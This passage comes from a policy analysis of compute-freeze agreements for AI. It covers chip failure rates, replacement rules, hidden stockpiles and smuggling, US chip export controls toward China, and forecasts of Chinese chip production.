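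Companies use a separate estimate of a server's life in their accounts, where they spread its cost over the years they expect to use it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google used to assume three or four years, but by 2023 all three had moved to six, according to SiliconANGLE. Only Amazon has since shortened its schedule, in 2025, according to *Big tech's $680bn buy-now-book-later problem* (Elder, 2026). The investor Michael Burry thinks the schedules are too long and will understate the largest companies' costs by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. In *Hyperscaler depreciation*, Cooper (2026) is not convinced that the estimates are unreasonable.

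It hardly matters for arms control who is right, because a chip that the accounts value at zero can still train a model. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, points out that old chips which still work don't prove that the accounting is right. If 1% of the stock fails each year, 94% of it will still work after six years. The claim that AI chips last "three years at the most" is weaker still, since Goedecke traced it to an anonymous investor's post quoting an anonymous Google architect.

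### Chips that fall behind

Most of the largest AI models are trained on recent chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, found that past chip generations were used to train the most advanced models ("frontier training") for roughly four years. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) concluded that the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and the newer H200, would probably remain useful at the frontier throughout 2026. Nvidia now releases a new generation about once a year instead of every two or three, so IFP expects future chips to fall out of use for frontier training sooner.

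The four-year figure is based on data from the research group Epoch AI. It measured the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, meaning a model among the ten largest by training compute when published. For the V100 and later designs, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5, but this covers only five designs. Epoch AI excluded any chip used for a frontier model in the previous seven months, since developers might use it again.

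Newer chips displace older ones because they deliver more computing performance per dollar. Epoch AI's price data show that the performance an average dollar bought rose by 49% a year between 2023 and the end of 2025 (plausible range 36% to 66%). Performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. IFP estimates that the previous-generation H200 gives about 70% of the training performance per dollar of the B300, the best Blackwell chip, so a Chinese lab with only H200s could still match an American training cluster by spending about 50% more.

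The four years reflect what developers do when they can buy better chips, not how long a frozen stock would last. If nobody can, the old chips remain the best available and may even rise in price. According to Zeoli, the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract fell to $1.70 an hour in October 2025, then climbed to $2.35 by March as capacity sold out. Falling behind hurts a party when its rival gets the new chips, because the rival's breakout time shortens while the party's own stays the same.

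### The survival formula

If chips fail at a steady rate, the number left after some years is

surviving chips = starting stock × e^(−failure rate × years)

Here e is about 2.718. Because the formula treats failures as happening continuously, losing 10% of the remaining chips each year corresponds to a failure rate of 0.105 rather than 0.10. At that rate, a frozen stock of 1 million H100-equivalents shrinks to 1,000,000 × e^(−0.105 × 5), or about 590,000, after five years.

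Now suppose that somebody runs a hidden factory, which makes 50,000 H100-equivalents in the first year and 50% more in each year after that.

| End of year | Frozen stock | Hidden output that year | Hidden total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 810,000 | 75,000 | 125,000 |
| 3 | 729,000 | 113,000 | 238,000 |
| 4 | 656,000 | 169,000 | 406,000 |
| 5 | 590,000 | 253,000 | 659,000 |

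The hidden producer passes the frozen stock in the fifth year. If its own chips also fail at 10% a year, it has only about 584,000 by then and doesn't pass the frozen stock until early in the sixth.

The failure rate makes little difference when hidden output grows by half every year. If the frozen stock loses 1% a year instead of 10%, it still has about 951,000 chips after five years, but the hidden total passes it before the end of the sixth. The lower failure rate delays the crossing by only about a year, because output growing that fast soon exceeds any fixed quantity. The failure rate matters much more if the hidden factory is small and never expands. At a constant 50,000 chips a year, the hidden total passes a stock losing 10% a year in the ninth year and one losing 1% in the seventeenth. When judging a freeze, it is therefore more urgent to find out whether hidden output can grow than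 to measure precisely how fast chips fail.

The formula also assumes that old chips fail no faster than new ones, which may not stay true over a decade. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) reports many more failures in Titan's old batch of GPUs than in its newer one, but the old batch may have been worse from the start. A cautious forecaster would also repeat the calculation with a failure rate that rises over time.

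### Three rules for replacing chips

An agreement that freezes the chip stock needs a rule on replacing broken chips. It could forbid replacement, allow one new chip for each broken one, or allow new chips up to a fixed total of computing capacity.

Suppose two parties each start with a million H100s and a breakout time of 12 months, and each loses 10% of its chips a year. One can get the newest chips, from its own factories or a friendly supplier, and the other can't get any. After five years, the party without new chips has 59% of its original capacity. Breakout time is inversely proportional to capacity if nothing else changes, so that party would need about 20 months.

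Under the first rule, both parties are in that position. Neither gains on the other, and both become easier to catch.

One-for-one replacement sounds just as strict, since the number of chips never rises. But the raw performance of each new chip has grown by about 1.6 times a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI. If that continues, a chip installed in the fifth year does the work of about ten H100s. The party with a supplier replaces 100,000 chips a year, each time with better ones, and its capacity grows like this:

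capacity next year = 0.9 × capacity this year + 100,000 × performance of a new chip

It reaches 1.06 million H100-equivalents after one year, 1.5 million after three and 2.85 million after five. By then its breakout time has dropped to about four months, even though it has the same number of chips as on the day it signed. If detection takes 4 months and response takes 3, as assumed earlier, its rivals lose their breakout margin in the fourth year.

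A limit on the number of chips also gives a party a reason to want failures. At a failure rate of 1%, the same party would have only 1.2 million H100-equivalents after five years, because it would get fewer chances to upgrade. It would therefore benefit from running its chips hot or reporting working chips as failed. If the treaty let it replace chips that still worked, it could replace the whole stock in the fifth year and have more than ten times its original capacity. A limit set in dollars or megawatts would have a similar flaw, because the amount of computing available per dollar and per megawatt rises every year.

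Under the third rule, the party with a supplier may replace only the capacity it loses. Its stock stays at a million H100-equivalents and its breakout time at 12 months. By the fifth year, it needs fewer than 10,000 new chips to replace 100,000 H100-equivalents of lost capacity.

| Rule | Breakout time after five years, with new chips | Breakout time after five years, without | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|
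| No replacement | 20 months | 20 months | None |
| One for one, by chip count | 4 months | 20 months | 25% |
| Up to a fixed total capacity | 12 months | 20 months | 11% |

The last column gives the share of future benefits that leaving would have to destroy to keep the party without new chips in the agreement. It uses the test for patient parties from the previous section and assumes that luck plays a large part in the race. By this measure, counting chips is the most dangerous rule. The fixed total is much better, but it still favours whoever can use the allowance. A ban on replacement is the most even-handed, provided that nobody has a hidden factory. If one party had one, and its output followed the table above, it would own about 1.25 million H100-equivalents after five years, including both declared and hidden chips. It could then break out in under ten months, while its honest rival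 would need twenty.

A fixed total also depends on how inspectors convert between chip types. Chips work faster when they store each number in fewer bits. According to IFP, the B300 does three times as many operations in a 4-bit format as in an 8-bit one, while Hopper chips cannot calculate in 4-bit at all. In late 2025, IFP knew of no frontier company that trained large models in a way that benefited from the 4-bit speed. If they all learned to train this way, a B300 would count as three times as many H100s, and a party that had filled its allowance with B300s would be well over the limit without buying any more chips.

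The right conversion also depends on the task. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, which helps more with running finished models than with training them. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6 times. A cap on operations per second would have missed much of that growth. This matters more if a violator could do dangerous things by running many copies of an existing model.

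### Who loses most

A freeze that sets the same limit for two parties can still affect them very differently, even if it forbids all replacement. Suppose one party has a good repair service and loses 1% of its chips a year, while the other can't get parts and loses 10%. After five years, their breakout times are about 12.6 and 20 months, respectively. The second party would stay in the treaty only if leaving destroyed at least about 10% of future benefits.

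A party with older chips is in an even weaker position. Its chips have already used up part of their working life, and the software they need may stop supporting them. According to Zeoli, Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from a new version of CUDA, the software most of its customers use to program its chips, in August 2025, eight years after that generation appeared. Older versions of CUDA still run on those chips, but the chips' owner would have to fix bugs without Nvidia's help.

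China might be at a disadvantage in repairing its chips but at an advantage in replacing them. Its labs train overwhelmingly on American chips, according to IFP, so losing foreign parts and software support would shrink its stock faster than America's. If the rules allowed replacement, its own factories could make up some of the loss, though IFP thinks Huawei's chips are less reliable. The definition of a spare part might therefore affect who ends up ahead as much as the number of chips does, yet negotiators could easily argue about the number for months and leave the definition to an annex. In *DumpsterCluster*, seven of the eight parts that failed were not GPUs. A treaty that froze AI chips but still allowed trade in processors and network cards would considerably slow the loss for a party without a chip factory.

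### Spare parts, lighter use and storage

An owner who expects a freeze can prepare by setting aside extra capacity. *DumpsterCluster* kept 10% extra to cover failures, and Cui and colleagues estimate that a large system like Delta would need 5% extra to keep jobs available 99.9% of the time. The owner could also use parts from some broken servers to repair others.

Better cooling helps too. In Titan, cold air entered at the bottom of each cabinet, and the GPUs at the top had lower survival rates. Goedecke reads the data as showing that even in the coolest of the three stacked cages, survival after six years ranged from over 90% in the lowest positions to a little over 60% in the highest. Running chips less hard should also help by keeping them cooler, but the studies of Titan and Delta don't isolate this effect.

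The most effective way to preserve chips may be to switch some of them off. Suppose a party runs half of its million chips, losing 10% of them a year, and stores the rest. If stored chips don't fail, it has about 795,000 left after five years, compared with 590,000 if it runs them all. Zero failures in storage is an assumption, but chips surely last longer in a dry, cool warehouse than in a data centre at full load. The party would lose half of the computing it could have used in the meantime, which a government planning to break out might accept but a company would not.

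Stored chips are also harder to find. A running AI chip draws around 1,000 watts, so a secret cluster of 100,000 needs some 100 megawatts before cooling, about as much as a small city, while chips in a warehouse need no power. Scher and colleagues propose to locate chips by combining supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, intelligence work, power monitoring, challenge inspections and whistleblowers. Power monitoring would miss stored chips, so finding them would depend on the other methods. Sales records are probably the best of these for chips that a large manufacturer sold openly, but much less useful for chips that were smuggled or made in a secret factory.

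The stockpile's owner would need a data centre to use it. A new gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and is visible from space long before it is finished. But when 41% of the declared chips have failed, the sites that housed them have spare racks, cooling and power, and a violator could move its stored chips there overnight. Inspectors would therefore need to track each site's unused power as well as count its working chips.

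A party could build up such a reserve by exaggerating its losses. Suppose it reports that 10% of its chips fail each year when only 1% do, and moves the difference into storage. After five years, it declares 590,000 chips but owns 951,000. Its rivals think it needs 20 months to break out, which would leave them a margin of 13 months. It actually needs less than 13 months, which leaves them a margin of less than 6 months.

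The lie would be hard to disprove from statistics alone, because the measured rates vary so much. Seeing that a server had left service wouldn't be enough either. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which studied a cluster of 504 GPUs, notes that operators remove machines for confirmed faults, for poor performance or as a precaution, so a removal doesn't always mean the hardware is defective. Inspectors would have to see the dead chips, match their serial numbers to the original declaration and watch them being shredded.

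## Allowing for export controls that can change overnight

An export control can change in days because one government decides it alone, whereas chips wear out gradually and both parties can anticipate it. For example, the US Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad took effect three days after the department filed it. Forecasters can put sensible limits on next year's chip failure rate, but next year's export policy is harder to predict because it may depend on an election, a summit or a scandal.

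A government that decides how many chips its rival can buy also partly controls how fast that rival could break out. If everyone expects the exporter to loosen its controls, the exporter is the declining party, because its rival's breakout time is about to fall. If everyone expects the exporter to tighten them, the buyer is the declining party and has the reason to leave the agreement early. A single announcement could reverse these positions.

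### Four years of reversals

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20, a chip weak enough to comply with them. China imported almost $18 billion worth, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). In April 2025, the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the H20, which halted exports. The government reversed course three months later, as Becher explains in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025), but sales didn't resume because Beijing then restricted H20 imports.

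The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce it. The rule remained in the regulations until November 2026, when the government formally withdrew most of it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a chip roughly six times as powerful as the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes the licensing rule that followed on 13 January, under which officials would judge applications case by case rather than refuse them by default. Shipments to China could not exceed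 half the equivalent shipments to American users, and the chips had to pass through a testing laboratory in the United States so that the government could collect its 25%. Some researchers estimated that China could buy just under a million H200s this way, more than twice the number of comparable chips they expected Chinese factories to make that year.

The Chinese government was less keen on foreign chips than Chinese companies were. Tang and Tran cite reports that regulators approved imports selectively, sometimes only if the buyer also bought a minimum share of Chinese chips. Officials also reportedly cautioned companies against buying foreign chips unless strictly necessary.

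We know how many AI chips the United States approved for sale to China, but not how many arrived. From December 2025 to May 2026, companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped". Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips in the third quarter. At about $30,000 each, roughly what an H100 cost in 2025, that is some 80,000 chips.

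On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping H200 chips to China. Kress did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). So in early December 2026, the United States still allows H200 sales to China under licence, but Nvidia has stopped shipping the chips there.

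Congress may soon tighten the rules again. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a set of bills restricting chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the bills needed to join the annual defence bill. The most important bill would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. China already can't buy these chips under licence, so it would lose nothing immediately, but the ban would stop a president from allowing sales after a friendly summit.

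### What a delivery does to breakout time

If computing capacity is the limit on a breakout, breakout time varies inversely with the stock of chips. Suppose a party has 2 million H100-equivalents and a breakout time of 12 months. If it imports another 500,000, its breakout time falls by a fifth, to 12 × 2 ÷ 2.5 = 9.6 months. If detection takes 4 months and response takes 3, its rivals' breakout margin falls by almost half, from 5 months to 2.6, because detection and response still take 7 months in total.

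| H100-equivalents added to 2 million | Breakout time | Breakout margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 5 months |
| 500,000 | 9.6 months | 2.6 months |
| 879,000 (as many chips as the US approved) | 8.3 months | 1.3 months |
| 3.4 million (as many as companies asked for) | 4.4 months | −2.6 months |

The last two rows treat every chip as equal to one H100, which will be too high if the applications included weaker models. A drafter can also turn the calculation round and ask how many chips a party could import before its rivals lost their whole margin:

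extra chips = stock × [breakout time ÷ (detection time + response time) − 1]

Here that is 2 million × (12 ÷ 7 − 1), or about 1.43 million. The true figure would be higher if part of a breakout didn't depend on chips. If 4 of the 12 months went to preparations that more chips couldn't speed up, an extra 500,000 chips would shorten only the other 8 months, and breakout time would fall to 10.4 months instead of 9.6.

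Tightening the controls later would stop new shipments but would not remove the chips already sold. If a government alternates between selling 500,000 chips one year and none the next, the buyer will have a million more after four years, minus any that have failed, and its breakout time will have fallen to 8 months. A policy that looks balanced on average would therefore steadily shorten the breakout time.

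Policy also changes much faster than the stock of chips. After a ban ends, manufacturers have to book production and packaging capacity, and the buyer's government may object. Sales in 2026 were small compared with the approvals. Parties to an agreement would do better to monitor deliveries than licences, although an announcement can matter immediately if it changes what the declining party expects.

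### Smuggled chips

Any count of China's computing capacity needs to include smuggled chips, because perhaps a third of that capacity arrived illegally. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips at both points. To measure diversion, its researchers added up the cases alleged in indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this total to account for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up to cover undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. To measure resale, they multiplied the number of sellers in China by the volume each one handled, and got 700,000. They ran both calculations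 many times with randomly drawn inputs to reflect their uncertainty, then combined the results, giving more weight to diversion.

The share of smuggling that investigators detect is largely a guess. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 25%, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged diversion. In one, American prosecutors charged people connected to the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of equipment. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported about 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 in Megaspeed's data centres. Nobody has shown that all the missing chips went to China.

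In CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026), a source says that smuggling cases "died inside Commerce" and that the Commerce Department's investigators turned to the FBI. If that is right, a lack of prosecutions is weak evidence that smuggling has stopped.

The uncertainty about smuggled chips is large enough to determine whether an agreement works. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories by the end of 2025. Adding the smuggled chips brings the total to between 1.5 million and 2.8 million. If the median total corresponded to a breakout time of 12 months, the breakout time would be 15 months at the low total and 8 months at the high total. The breakout margin would then be a comfortable 8 months at the low total but only 1 month at the high total.

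Smuggling also offsets part of any tightening of export controls. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute rises from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because the H20 ban made smuggling more profitable. Smuggled chips would also complicate the declaration of stocks at the start of a freeze. Selling these chips is legal inside China, but owners might hide them for fear of American sanctions or of exposing a supplier. A promise not to punish anyone for how they acquired declared chips would probably make the baseline more accurate.

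### Chips rented abroad

A company can also use chips it doesn't own. *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China by the American AI company Anthropic, cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models on export-controlled chips in Southeast Asian data centres. American law restricted the sale of chips but not remote access to them. The House of Representatives voted 369–22 in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill.

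The Commerce Department went ahead without it in November. Its new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the site will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already do so have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also adds a licence requirement for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned customers.

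"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it handles. That is about 760 H100s, which is tiny by the standards of frontier training. But at the speed assumed earlier, a cluster just under this threshold could still complete a training run of 10^24 operations, the largest that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows, in about a month. A customer might also split its work between providers. Some experts whom Tang and Tran consulted thought the threshold might need to be ten times lower if a sensitive job could run across ten clusters. A lower threshold would expose far more ordinary customers to monitoring.

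Rented chips usually shorten a breakout less than owned ones, because the provider can cut off access. Suppose the party with 2 million chips rents 500,000 more abroad and uses all of them in a secret breakout. Its rivals find out after 4 months and immediately get the rented chips disconnected. By then the violator has done 10 million of the 24 million chip-months it needs, and the other 14 million take 7 months on its own chips. It finishes after 11 months, compared with 9.6 if it had owned all 2.5 million chips. If the host country refuses to disconnect the rented chips, they are as useful to the violator as its own.

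Nobody has published a reliable total for rented capacity. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes it. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026), the Commerce Department did not quantify it when announcing the rule. An agreement would have to require cloud companies to report how much computing they provide to each country's firms. Otherwise, a party could stay below its limit at home and rent more computing abroad.

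### Could restrictions provoke a weak state to fight?

In the bargaining models of Fearon and Powell, the declining side starts the war, while a rising state does better to wait. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) explains why a weak state might fight even while it is rising, if a stronger rival restricts its growth.

In their model, a challenger needs resources from abroad, and a hegemon can make those resources expensive or take a share of what the challenger produces. The challenger invests first. Then the hegemon makes an offer, which the challenger can accept or fight over. The hegemon can't credibly promise to leave the challenger most of the gains, because once the investment exists, the hegemon will press for the best terms its power allows. Expecting this, the challenger invests too little. Even at peace, the two sides therefore lose some of the output they could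 have shared, and they lose more when the challenger is weaker.

A simple example shows how much of the gain from investment can be lost under peace. Suppose investing an amount I costs I and produces 2√I. The best investment is 1, which yields a net gain of 1. But if the challenger has a chance p of winning a war, it can bargain for only a fraction p of each extra unit of output. Under peace it therefore invests p², which loses (1 − p)² of the possible gain. The loss is 49% if p is 0.3 and 16% if p is 0.6.

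In the two-period version of the model, war breaks out if

δL > (1 + δ)C

where L is the gain that peace would waste in the second period and C is the combined cost of war to both sides in each period. For patient states, L has to be more than twice C. A challenger with p = 0.3 would therefore fight if the combined cost were below about 0.245 a period, while one with p = 0.6 would fight only if it were below 0.08. Weakness makes victory less likely, but it makes peace worse too, and in this model the second effect can matter more.

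Monteiro and Debs apply the theory to Japan in 1941. Japan's economy was 23% the size of America's in 1940, up from 15% in 1929, so Japan was weak but rising. It imported much of its oil from the United States. On 24 July 1941, Japan began advancing into Southeast Asia to secure its own resources, and the next day the United States stopped selling it oil. Japan's leaders had to choose between accepting economic decline and fighting a much larger country. In December, they attacked Pearl Harbor. Monteiro and Debs don't claim that economic motives were the only cause, and other scholars put more weight on Japanese overconfidence.

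Chip controls resemble the oil embargo in some ways. The United States controls an input that China wants for economic growth, restricts it because that growth could become military power, and is not bound by any agreement to keep supplying it. Beijing's caution about the H20 and H200 looks like the underinvestment the theory predicts, since a country has little reason to build an industry around a supply that a rival can cut off.

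The theory fits poorly as a prediction of war, though. A country without oil soon has to ground its aircraft, while one that can't buy new chips keeps nearly all the ones it has. China also has chip factories, a far larger economy relative to America's than Japan had, and nuclear weapons, which make C enormous. Fighting wouldn't solve the problem either, because many of the best chips come from Taiwan, where a war could wreck the factories. The theory is more useful for predicting whether China would sign an agreement and stay in it. A government that expects its rival to go on restricting its growth gains less from keeping the peace, so it has less to lose by leaving the agreement.

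### A lead to bargain with, or a reason not to sign

Anthropic argues that controls make cooperation more likely. In its view, the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it stopped smuggling, closed off foreign data centres and prevented Chinese companies from copying American models. It thinks safety talks would then have the best chance of success, because the United States would have more influence and its companies would feel less pressure to release models without careful testing. One study that Anthropic cites estimates that tighter restrictions would give America about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. The Institute for Progress estimates that a lab with only H200s could match an American training cluster by spending 50% more, which also suggests that selling these chips to China would give away much of the lead.

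This argument has some merit for an agreement on breakout. A party that starts further behind takes longer to reach a dangerous capability, so the other side has more time to detect a violation and can accept less intrusive inspections. Controls also give the United States something to trade. China might accept limits or inspectors in return for chips, but it would have little reason to make those concessions for chips it could already buy.

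But the United States can bargain with its lead only if it is willing to give some of it up. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies, recommends policies to preserve and extend the lead, and in its better scenario for 2028 the lead is still growing. For Beijing, a growing American lead presents the commitment problem again, with China as the declining party.

The opposing view is that Beijing has little reason to trust an agreement that leaves the United States in sole control of chip exports. The United States could sign a treaty setting equal limits, then cut off chips or spare parts and let China's computing capacity decline. The record since 2022 would do little to reassure a Chinese negotiator. When Congress moved to add three chip measures to the defence bill in July 2026, China denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as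 threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Tang and Tran add that strict conditions on a sale raise fears of espionage and encourage a country to rely on its own computing. Whether controls also speed up Chinese chip-making is a separate dispute.

Both views can be right at different stages. Export controls may help bring China into negotiations but then make it reluctant to sign, unless the agreement specifies what will happen to the controls afterwards.

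### Should an agreement bind export policy?

The main reason to include export policy is that a chip limit is of little use if one party can stop the other from reaching it. Even a fixed total capacity favours whichever side can replace its failed chips, and a guaranteed supply would remove that advantage. Monteiro and Debs make the related point that trade institutions such as the World Trade Organization can reduce the risk of conflict by giving a powerful state more to lose if it singles out a weaker one. A treaty could do the same for chips, provided breaking a promise on exports counted as a violation in its own right.

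There are serious arguments against a right to buy chips. Export controls serve purposes that an AI agreement wouldn't remove, such as keeping chips away from China's armed forces and police. The right would also benefit a government that planned to import as many chips as it could and then leave the agreement. And an export ban is one of the few responses to a violation that the United States could impose within days, although it would do little about chips already delivered.

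American politics is another obstacle. A president can easily reverse a Commerce Department rule, but not a law, and lawmakers in both parties want a say. Senate Democrats were pressing Trump over his dealings with Xi during the September summit, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), and Republicans are behind some of the bills in the defence package. Withholding the best chips from China may soon be required by law, but Beijing could put little trust in a presidential promise to keep selling it other chips unless Congress had approved it.

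The most workable compromise is probably for the treaty to set binding quantities and leave the rest of export law alone. It would specify how many H100-equivalents of new capacity each party could receive in a year, and the exporter could suspend deliveries only in response to a violation. The exporter could still refuse to sell to a particular army supplier or to sell its best chip, as long as other buyers could obtain the agreed amount. The limit should be a fixed number. The January 2026 rule tied China's allowance to shipments within the United States, so a boom in American purchases would have raised the Chinese limit too.

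That number has to leave room for mistakes. In the example with 2 million chips, imports of 1.43 million would use up the whole margin, but the gap between the low and high estimates of smuggling is already about 1.3 million. Unless inspectors could narrow that gap, almost nothing would be left for legal sales.

Unused allowances also need a rule, since Beijing has more than once discouraged purchases that Washington allowed. If China could carry forward 250,000 H100-equivalents a year, after four years it could order a million at once and cut its breakout time from 12 months to 8 without breaking any limit. An allowance that expired each year would prevent this jump, but it would also give China a reason to buy chips it otherwise wouldn't.

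## Projecting domestic chip production

Forecasting breakout times also requires estimating how many chips each party can produce at home. The United States can buy the best chips from friendly suppliers, so the harder question is how many China can make. The main Chinese companies are Huawei, which designs Ascend AI chips; SMIC, which manufactures processors; and CXMT, which makes memory.

### What it takes to make an AI chip

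The first requirement is lithography, which uses light to transfer a pattern onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes commercial EUV machines, and export controls have kept them out of China. Chinese factories use older immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and print a single layer in several passes to get finer detail. This works for chips of the 7-nanometre generation, but the extra passes slow production and raise costs.

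SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. The process that Taiwan's TSMC will use for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. SMIC's next process should fit only about 20% more than its current best.

SMIC also loses part of its output to defects. The share of dies (individual pieces of silicon) that work is called the yield, and it falls steeply as dies get larger, because one flaw can ruin a whole die. There are no reliable public figures for SMIC's yields, but Epoch AI gives an illustration. If 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone chips worked, then at the same density of defects

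yield = 0.7^(die area ÷ 137)

Only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. The formula gives about 18% for the 665 mm² dies in Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, and 35% for the 400 mm² dies in the 2026 model, the Ascend 950. Huawei probably chose smaller dies to improve yield, even though the Ascend 950 has only about half the computing performance of an H100, compared with about three quarters for the 910C.

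A processor also needs fast memory beside it, or it spends much of its time waiting for data. The usual solution is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers build by stacking memory dies. Packaging then joins the memory to the processor. China is strong in packaging because its companies have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades and can still import most of the machines that bond dies together. Besi, a leading maker of these machines, got 45% of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of that year.

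### Memory is the limit for now

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Epoch AI reached this estimate by adding up the memory Huawei could get from each source.

| Chip | Made in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 |
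| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

Only 16% of these chips use Chinese HBM. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects the supply to run out this year. After that, Huawei will depend on smugglers and on CXMT. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase its HBM production from 30,000 wafer starts a month in 2026 to 100,000 in 2028. If so, Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028 without foreign memory. That is only slightly more than the 880,000 it will make this year, because much of the new Chinese memory would only replace the foreign stockpile.

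Even that may be optimistic. Downing reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026) that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November. Huawei was shipping some under its own name without identifying the supplier. In early December, it asked prospective buyers of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, to bring their own HBM, as Peddie reports in *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (2026). Huawei's researchers are due to present a custom HBM design in February, with an interface twice as wide as that of the newest standard, but a design at the conference-paper stage is still far from production.

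### When China might make its own lithography machines

If memory stops being the bottleneck, Huawei will need more processors from SMIC, and SMIC will need more lithography machines. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. It can still buy one model of immersion DUV machine, though a bill in Congress would block those sales too.

Chinese alternatives exist, but only in small numbers. A Shanghai company has delivered its first five immersion DUV machines, and DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) describes the tests now under way at the much coarser 28-nanometre level. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts Chinese output at five machines a year against ASML's 130, and adds that China's prototype EUV machine has not made any chips. In October, a start-up showed a 15-watt EUV light source, which is only one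 part of an EUV machine. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts the light source three to five years from mass production.

*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) uses ASML's history as a guide. ASML shipped its first EUV tools in 2006, but chipmakers didn't use EUV for commercial production until 2019. On this basis, the paper's starting estimate for large-scale use of Chinese machines is the mid-2030s for DUV at 7 nanometres and the late 2030s for EUV. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis is more optimistic and predicts fully domestic DUV tools and "pre-commercial" EUV tools by 2030. The two forecasts conflict on DUV, which matters more for the next decade because it determines how many 7-nanometre chips China can make. They may not conflict much on EUV, since ASML's machines were arguably pre-commercial for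 13 years.

A government planning a breakout could use machines that no company would find profitable. But it would still need hundreds of thousands of working chips, so slow machines and low yields would limit it too.

### Rival projections, and how the early ones did

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, which McGuire wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated in December 2025 how Huawei's total computing output would compare with Nvidia's. The table shows those estimates alongside Epoch AI's figures from September 2026.

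| Projection | Main assumption | Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median | 400,000 chips in 2025, 1 million in 2026, 2 million in 2027 | Under 3%, falling to 1% by 2027 |
| McGuire, aggressive | 800,000, then 2 million, then 4 million | 5% in 2025, 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 |
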